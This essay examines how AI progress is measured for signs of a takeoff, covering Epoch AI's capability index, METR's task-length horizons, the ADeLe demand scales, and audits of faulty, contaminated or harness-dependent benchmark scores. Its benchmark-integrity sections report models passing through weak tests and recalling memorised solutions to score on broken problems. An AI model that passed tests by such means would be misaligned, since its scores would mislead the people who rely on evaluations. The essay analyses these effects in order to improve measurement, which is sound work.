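Epoch AI now fits the live index with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number as well as the best one. The method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less noise near the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 points around an expected score of 50%, they should scatter by 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The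 collection has also grown slightly, to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### What the index has recorded

In the 2025 data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

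To convert these units into ECI points, note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI, using data from September 1, 2026, finds 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 6 for the non-reasoning models that came before or alongside them. These are some of the models that led one group or the other when they came out:

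| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

New leaders now appear often enough to give a fairly dense series of scores. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted little more than three months. However, the gap between successive leaders can be much smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. Fable 5 scores 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty interval for each model is about six points wide.

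The intervals also widen above 150 because the scale has no fixed point there. Some of that error probably moves all the top models up or down together, which hardly affects their ranking but does affect the slope. If the fit has stretched the upper part of the scale, recent progress will look too fast compared with progress between 130 and 150.

By mid-November 2026, the highest ECI among 240 models was 173. Extending the September trend gives 168.0 for November 12, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so 173 is above the trend line but within the interval. Part of the excess may not be progress. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 150.0 in the September data and 152 in November, though the model had not changed. Two points are about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. A test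 for acceleration should therefore take the whole series from one edition of the index and never add a new figure to an old table.

The index is also limited to models with published benchmark scores. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released.

### Is a point always worth the same?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An interval scale must have this property, but here it depends on choosing this particular formula for the S-shaped curve.

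Suppose we replace every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D, and then use the logarithms of the new numbers in the formula. Every predicted score stays the same, so we can't use benchmark results to decide which scale is right. But a model line that rose from 1 to 2 to 3 in successive years on the old scale rises from 2.7 to 7.4 to 20.1 on the new one, so steady progress becomes exponential. Ho and colleagues chose their formula because it was simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow S-shaped curves. These are reasonable grounds, but they don't prove that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

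Evidence from outside the benchmarks supports the scale a little. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability scores with the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of task length using about 60% of the models with both figures, then checked it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). When the index began, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of task length.

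The scale can also be compared with computing power. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained using the same recipe. Capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training. With ten times as much computation, it rose by about 0.28 units in one family and 0.46 in another. The unit is therefore close to a measure of effective compute, which counts progress as extra computing power, but the results vary too much between families for an exact conversion. Twelve models from one company are also weak evidence for a scale that covers the whole industry.

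Both comparisons support counting in doublings or tenfold steps, but someone who thinks the tenth doubling of task length matters far more than the first would not find them convincing.

### Does one number suffice?

The formula assumes that a model's abilities rise and fall together, which is largely true of language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. They also found strong evidence for a general factor, a single underlying variable that accounts for much of what the scores have in common, but left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned.

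A result like this can look stronger than it is if the sample contains many adapted copies of the same few base models, because it then has fewer independent cases than the total suggests. Differences in the models' size and age matter more. Height and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, but the link mostly disappears among adults of the same age. In the same way, a model trained with more computing power and better data will do better at both law and arithmetic, even if the two abilities have nothing else in common. A general factor across small and large models may therefore largely measure the resources their developers put into them.

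Benchmark scores in Epoch AI's data vary mainly along one dimension, with a smaller second one. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best mix uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched their capability score. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because a high value means strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

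Because of this second dimension, a model's ECI can give a poor prediction of its FrontierMath score. GPT-5 Pro has an ECI of 150.3 and scored 20% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.7 and scored about 75%. Fitting the S-shaped curve to those two points gives a difficulty of about 155 and a slope of about 0.3. The curve predicts 90% for Claude Fable 5, which scored 88%, but it predicts 19% for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 5%. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Pro have nearly the same ECI, yet GPT-5 Pro solved four times as many of the Tier 4 problems. It also solved 48% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 14% for Opus 4.5.

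Ho and colleagues find the same pattern in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind aim for different strengths. Most predictions were still fairly good, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

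These residuals are small enough to ignore when comparing 2023 with 2026. They matter more when we look for the start of a takeoff, because the abilities that AI research needs could improve faster than the others. Suppose 10 of 40 equally informative benchmarks test coding, and a new model improves by 10 points in coding but not in anything else. The general index would rise by about 2.5 points, which is two months of ordinary progress and would attract no attention.

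For this reason it makes sense to publish narrower indexes alongside the general one. Epoch AI does so for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, using the same scale as the general index. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

The general index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Classical item response theory uses the answer to each question, but Ho and colleagues use the average score on each benchmark, because that is all that has been published for many benchmarks. Splitting a coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore make coding count double in the fit, even though the questions were the same. The researchers would like to use answers to individual questions in future.

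### The objection that there is no IQ for AI

Some critics reject the idea of a general score for AI. An IQ score is useful because it helps psychologists predict how well a person will do at things they haven't tried. But AI abilities, the critics say, have repeatedly arrived in an order nobody expected. Machines beat the world's best chess players long before they could hold a conversation, and later models wrote fluent essays but failed to count the letters in a word. A human with the same exam results would not have had these gaps. The critics conclude that if we can't use a model's score to predict what it will be able to do next, the score is only a vague impression expressed as a number, and arguments about takeoff that rely on it have no real content.

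The critics are right that a general score is a poor guide to particular abilities. We can't tell from an ECI of 170 whether a model can run a laboratory. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test but warns that a single value means nothing in isolation. The comparison is also misleading because testers reset the average human IQ to 100 whenever they revise a test, whereas the ECI has to be free to rise.

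But we need much less than this from a measure of the pace of progress. We can track inflation with a consumer price index without knowing its cause, or assuming that bread and train tickets share some underlying property that sets their prices. The index can show that prices are rising twice as fast as last year even if it predicts next month's price of eggs poorly. In the same way, a summary of many benchmarks can show a change of pace whether the common factor is intelligence, computing power or developers' efforts. It requires only that the scores mostly move together and that the benchmarks represent the abilities we care about.

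The ECI meets the first condition fairly well but does less well on the second. Ho and colleagues say that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work. The index also doesn't include price or speed. The collection changes over time, as benchmarks for harder tasks replace older ones that every good model has mastered. If the new benchmarks happen to test what developers have recently learned to train, the slope may rise because the mix of benchmarks changed.

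### Eighteen scales instead of one

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe each question by what it demands instead of using a single score. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and a written rubric with examples defines each level.

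A language model uses the rubrics to assign each question a level on each of the 18 scales. A hard question about chemistry might get 4 for scientific knowledge, 2 for logical reasoning and 0 for social understanding. The researchers annotated questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models on them. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as in the ECI, so each model has a profile of 18 numbers. They could also use the annotations to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, including questions from benchmarks they had held back.

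The main difference from the ECI is that ADeLe bases a question's difficulty on what the question contains, rather than on how badly models do on a benchmark. A question's level therefore stays the same when new models arrive, which is a considerable advantage for a long series of measurements. Failures are also easier to interpret, because a low score on a mathematics test might come from weak reasoning or from long and confusing instructions, and ADeLe rates these demands on different scales.

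The rubrics have their own problems. People chose the 18 scales and wrote the level descriptions, and the levels are only ordinal. Level 5 has no upper limit, so it groups everything from very hard questions to those no human could answer, which is the range where an observer of a takeoff would most want to distinguish between questions. A language model also has to judge the questions reliably, which becomes harder when they are beyond its own ability.

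Watching 18 scales also produces more false alarms than watching one. If each scale had a 5% chance of showing a spurious acceleration in a given year, and the scales were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%. To reduce false alarms, an observer could require acceleration on several scales at once, or name in advance the few scales that matter most for AI research.

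### Why old correlations may fail for a new kind of system

Nearly all the models behind the index are large neural networks first trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it the same, and their developers compete on the same benchmarks. The difficulties and slopes in the fit therefore describe what is hard for systems of that kind, and different things might be hard for a system built differently.

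A scale fitted to AI models can describe people badly. Some puzzles that almost any adult can do are hard for AI models, and many exams that defeat most adults are now easy for the models. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 150, estimated from AI models' results, and a person scores 95% on the first and 5% on the second. The best-fitting single capability is 150, which predicts 50% on both benchmarks and is 45 percentage points off on each. The fit would still produce an ECI for this person, even though it wouldn't reflect how well they do on either benchmark.

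An AI system could fit just as badly. A program designed only to invent better training methods might do poorly on general knowledge and image tests, and Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field. Such a program could start a takeoff while ranked in the middle. Another difficulty is that a system that kept learning on the job for months might do no better than its rivals on short tests but far better by the end of a long project.

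The correlations may have weakened already. Much of the progress in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and the long-running benchmarks concentrate on those subjects. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the faster progress since 2024 may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers.

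An observer can check whether the old scale still suits a new model by publishing the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, with the index. If the new model's scores are about as close to the predictions as earlier models' scores were, the scale probably still suits it. If the model beats the predictions by 30 points on some benchmarks and misses them by 30 on others, its ECI averages abilities that no longer rise and fall together, and the separate scores are a better guide. Residuals cannot reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks tests.

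## Measuring ability by the length of the tasks completed

A point on the ECI has meaning only within the index, whereas METR, the independent evaluator, measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and explained how METR calculates it.

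### From test results to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, which takes 8 hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

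Skilled professionals then do the tasks while being timed. They had about five years' experience on average, and the study used over 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates instead.

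The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes humans, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as the ECI's, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of inferring it from models' scores.

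This invented example has five tasks and two models, with eight attempts at each task.

| Human time | Model A: passes | Curve for A | Model B: passes | Curve for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 96% | 8 | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 6 | 83% | 8 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 50% | 6 | 83% |
| 64 minutes | 2 | 17% | 4 | 53% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 4% | 2 | 20% |

The best-fitting curve for A crosses 50% at 16 minutes and 80% at about 5 minutes, so these are its 50% and 80% horizons. B's are about 71 and 19 minutes. B passed the 64-minute task in half its attempts, but its 50% horizon is a little longer than 64 minutes because the curve is fitted to all five tasks. If B came out a year after A, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5.6 months.

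### What the unit means

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans makes very different systems comparable. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. That is an insider's opinion, but a manager who doesn't know what 160 ECI points mean will understand what a five-hour job is.

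The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as doing a one-hour task a thousand times.

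A model can have a 50% success rate on tasks at its horizon while always passing some of them and always failing others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again would help.

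### The series and the March 2026 correction

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Version of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 2025 paper |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | January 2026 |
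| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After the March correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The January figures come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In June, METR gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust.

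An estimate of a single model's time horizon can be very uncertain. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The trend is known more precisely, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon and leaves the slope much the same. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), though the doubling time depends on the period chosen.

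On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fit from producing extreme values. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and is the main reason the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. Strong regularization can make the fitted curve too flat. This hardly matters for a model whose horizon is in the middle of the suite, but a model that passes most tasks has its 50% point near or beyond the longest ones, and a flatter curve moves that point to even longer tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of its four-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at 17.5 hours if its slope, β, is 0.65 for each doubling of task length, and at 19.8 hours if β is 0.6.

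A mistake of this kind looks like acceleration because it inflates the newest results most. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. Changing the suite had a larger effect on GPT-5, raising its horizon from 137 minutes to 214 although the model had not changed. As with the ECI, a test for acceleration should use one version of the estimates throughout.

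METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are advancing fast and have become more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and METR finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

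### Why the measure is weakest where a takeoff would appear

In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. The January suite increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but few of them took 16 hours or more, and few of the long tasks had measured human completion times.

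Suppose that a model's horizon depends on how many of 31 eight-hour tasks it passes. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6 per doubling. A model that passes 22 of the tasks then has a horizon of about 22 hours, and one that passes 25 has a horizon of about 42 hours, so three more passes nearly double the horizon. Chance in the selection of tasks could make either estimate too high or too low by a factor of about 2.6.

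Now suppose the best horizon is 16 hours. After six months it will be 45 hours if it doubles every four months, and 128 hours if it doubles every two. With the same margin of error, the measured horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 118 hours in the first case and from 49 to 333 in the second. A measurement of 80 hours is compatible with both, so METR could miss a twofold acceleration for half a year. Testing successive models on the same tasks removes some of the error, but it helps less near the ceiling, where a new model's gain depends on the few tasks that earlier models failed. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon.

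Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow to prepare. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of 100 hours would take 6,000 hours, more than twice as long as all the human attempts in the original study. A task that takes one person four months also takes at least four months to time, and the best horizon may have doubled again by then. METR can estimate the times instead, but the top of the scale then becomes its least certain part.

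### Converting ECI points into hours

Another way past the ceiling is to estimate horizons from the ECI, which has harder benchmarks. The line that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and task length, with its R² of 0.85, gives this conversion:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is capability in the paper's units. For o3, which has a capability of 2.51, the formula gives 108 minutes, close to METR's 110. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 37 minutes, well short of METR's 60.

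For progress of 0.55 units a year, the paper gives a doubling time of about 5 months in the main text and about 4 months in a footnote. The footnote is correct, because the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, which is one doubling every 4.1 months. Five months would be correct for 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval.

The forecast for October 2028 has a similar problem. Ho and colleagues convert a capability of about 4.4 into 17 weeks, but the formula gives about 1,920 hours. That is 48 weeks at 40 hours a week, or 11 weeks at 24 hours a day.

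On the public index, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, so at 14 points a year it doubles every 3.8 months. The best ECI in mid-November 2026 was 173, which converts to a horizon of more than 100 hours. We shouldn't put much trust in that figure, because the researchers fitted the line to models with horizons of a few hours at most.

The R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because capability and task length both rose steadily over the period, like height and vocabulary in growing children. Ho and colleagues got an even higher R², 0.97, from FrontierMath alone, but with only about ten models. A good fit during steady growth doesn't show whether the relationship would hold if one of the measures suddenly sped up. A monitor who calculates horizons from the ECI also no longer has two independent measures to compare.

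### Does human time track difficulty for machines?

Some tasks take people a long time but are easy for machines. Copying out a thousand addresses by hand takes hours, for example, but a short script can do it instantly. METR tries to exclude such cases by requiring tasks that nobody can easily split into independent pieces. In the 2025 study, the time a task took people predicted the models' average success on it well, with an R² of 0.83.

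Even when task length predicts difficulty well overall, it can be a poor measure of difficulty over part of its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rises at close to a constant rate with each doubling. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

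Suppose raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 0.2 units of improvement, and raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 1 unit. If models improve at a steady half a unit a year, the first step takes about five months and the second takes two years. The best real models went from 3 minutes to 30 between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the faster growth in that period may be an effect of measuring ability by task length. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because later horizons are all above 30 minutes.

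The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR used some of its own software fixes as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

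If the times people take to complete the tasks were all overestimated by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide time horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

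Errors that depend on a task's length are more serious because they can change the doubling time. One could arise if stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, which the same reanalysis could not test. Kwa and colleagues found another in SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. The human times for SWE-bench were estimates, and they were too low for the easiest tasks. If tasks that really take 10 minutes are labelled as 2.5 minutes, a rise from 10 minutes to 80 looks like five doublings instead of three. Estimated human times for very long tasks could distort the newest part of METR's series in the same way.

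### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. This seriously limits their use as a measure of general intelligence, but it matters less for detecting a takeoff, since much of AI research is software work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, using a version that needs less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons, though the data for many of these fields were weaker than for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so one model might manage hours of work in one field and seconds in another.

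The more worrying limitation is that the tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the set. This is reassuring about the trend, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no task scored above 8 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

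Automatic grading also gives credit for work that people would reject. Maintainers turned down about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. In the November update, METR tested judgment more directly. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

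Another common objection is that no employer would accept a 50% failure rate. METR uses 50% partly because it can measure that point best. Estimating a 99% horizon would require a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. In the 2025 study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the choice made little difference to the trend. The gap between the two has since widened, and METR's first 80% estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of the model's 50% horizon.

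Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such horizons with companies' records of their own work. He finds that, at 80% success, horizons calculated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may depend on whose working times are used to measure task length. If OpenAI's estimates assume staff who know its code, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold.

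A constant gap would not affect the detection of a takeoff, but Naam also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for AI agents on the company's research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can draw METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is not far from the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the table, but the results suggest that Naam is right about reliable work, even though agents' chances on longer jobs are improving quickly.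 Someone who tracked only the 50% horizon could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone who tracked only the 80% horizon.

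## Testing a candidate system and judging whether its score can be trusted

Every estimate of a trend depends on raw test results, and these can be far too high or too low. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from the same games on the same day. Neither score was a mistake, but the model had different software around it in each test. The change in software moved the score by more than the gap between Claude Opus 5's score in July and Astra's in September.

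For detecting a takeoff, the most dangerous errors are those that change from one test to the next.

### Constant errors and growing errors

The table shows four invented series of three yearly tests and the acceleration factor for each.

| Error | True scores | Size of the error | Measured scores | True factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100, 110, 120 | −6, −6, −6 | 94, 104, 114 | 1 | 1 |
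| Growing steadily | 100, 110, 120 | 0, +2, +4 | 100, 112, 124 | 1 | 1 |
| Growing ever faster | 100, 110, 120 | 0, +2, +10 | 100, 112, 130 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Setting in late | 100, 110, 130 | 0, 0, −10 | 100, 110, 120 | 2 | 1 |

The constant error makes the level wrong but leaves the slope unchanged. The steadily growing error makes progress look 20% faster than it is, but it inflates both years' gains equally, so the acceleration factor is still right. The error that grows ever faster looks like an acceleration. The late error hides a real acceleration, which could happen if only the newest model is good enough to reach a limit of the test.

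### Faulty test items

Some test items have wrong answers or unfair grading. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model reads a bug report and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

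At least six engineers checked each of these problems, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't specify. One set of tests used a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

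The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody can solve them honestly, a perfect model would score only about 84%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. The odds of solving a problem rose by only 42% if we count all 500 problems, but 3.5-fold if we count only the roughly 418 others. The same faulty problems make little difference to measured progress in the middle of the scale but can hide most of it near the top.

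OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Software agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

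Some of the tests here reject correct fixes, which lowers a model's score, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which raises it. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because only 70% of the tasks are sound. An audit should therefore include problems that models pass. The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find faults that favour the model.

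FrontierMath had more errors than Epoch AI first thought. Experts who reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the second version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking stayed similar but scores rose for all models.

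A series that joins old scores to new ones would therefore contain a jump that doesn't reflect an improvement in any model. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies on secondary figures, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old version of Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The correction can't easily explain the whole increase. A score of 35% is 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 29 of the 41 that remained, or 71%. Different settings or luck probably contributed.

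### Test problems that the model has already seen

A model's training data may include a test problem, or even its solution. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because its problems come from public code. To find out how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each problem, varying its approach over 15 turns to draw out details that the models could produce only from memory. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's ID.

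Memory is most useful on the faulty problems, where skill alone is not enough. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a particular version of the software. These 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. We can't conclude that the gain came entirely from memory, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

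This error tends to grow because each new model trains on more recent data, which contains more discussion of popular benchmarks. If many solutions become public at about the same time, the error can look like acceleration.

The usual check is to compare scores on problems the developer could have seen with scores on problems it could not. FrontierMath allows this comparison for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems and has access to all but a holdout set. In the old version of Tier 4, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, we would expect a higher success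 rate on the 28 than on the 20.

Comparing a model's scores on problems whose solutions its developer has with its scores on problems whose solutions the developer lacks can miss a fairly large advantage from contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, among the easier problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI did not find this difference significant. The difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so contamination could have added ten points to the first figure without making the difference significant.

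### Harness and budget

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It determines the model's tools and memory and how long the model can work. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed.

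A label such as "high effort" is a poor description of a budget, because more reasoning effort does not always mean a higher score or a higher cost. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" and 17.5% at "low", and the run at maximum effort cost about half as much as the run at "none". In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% at "none", well above the 62.7% it reached at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

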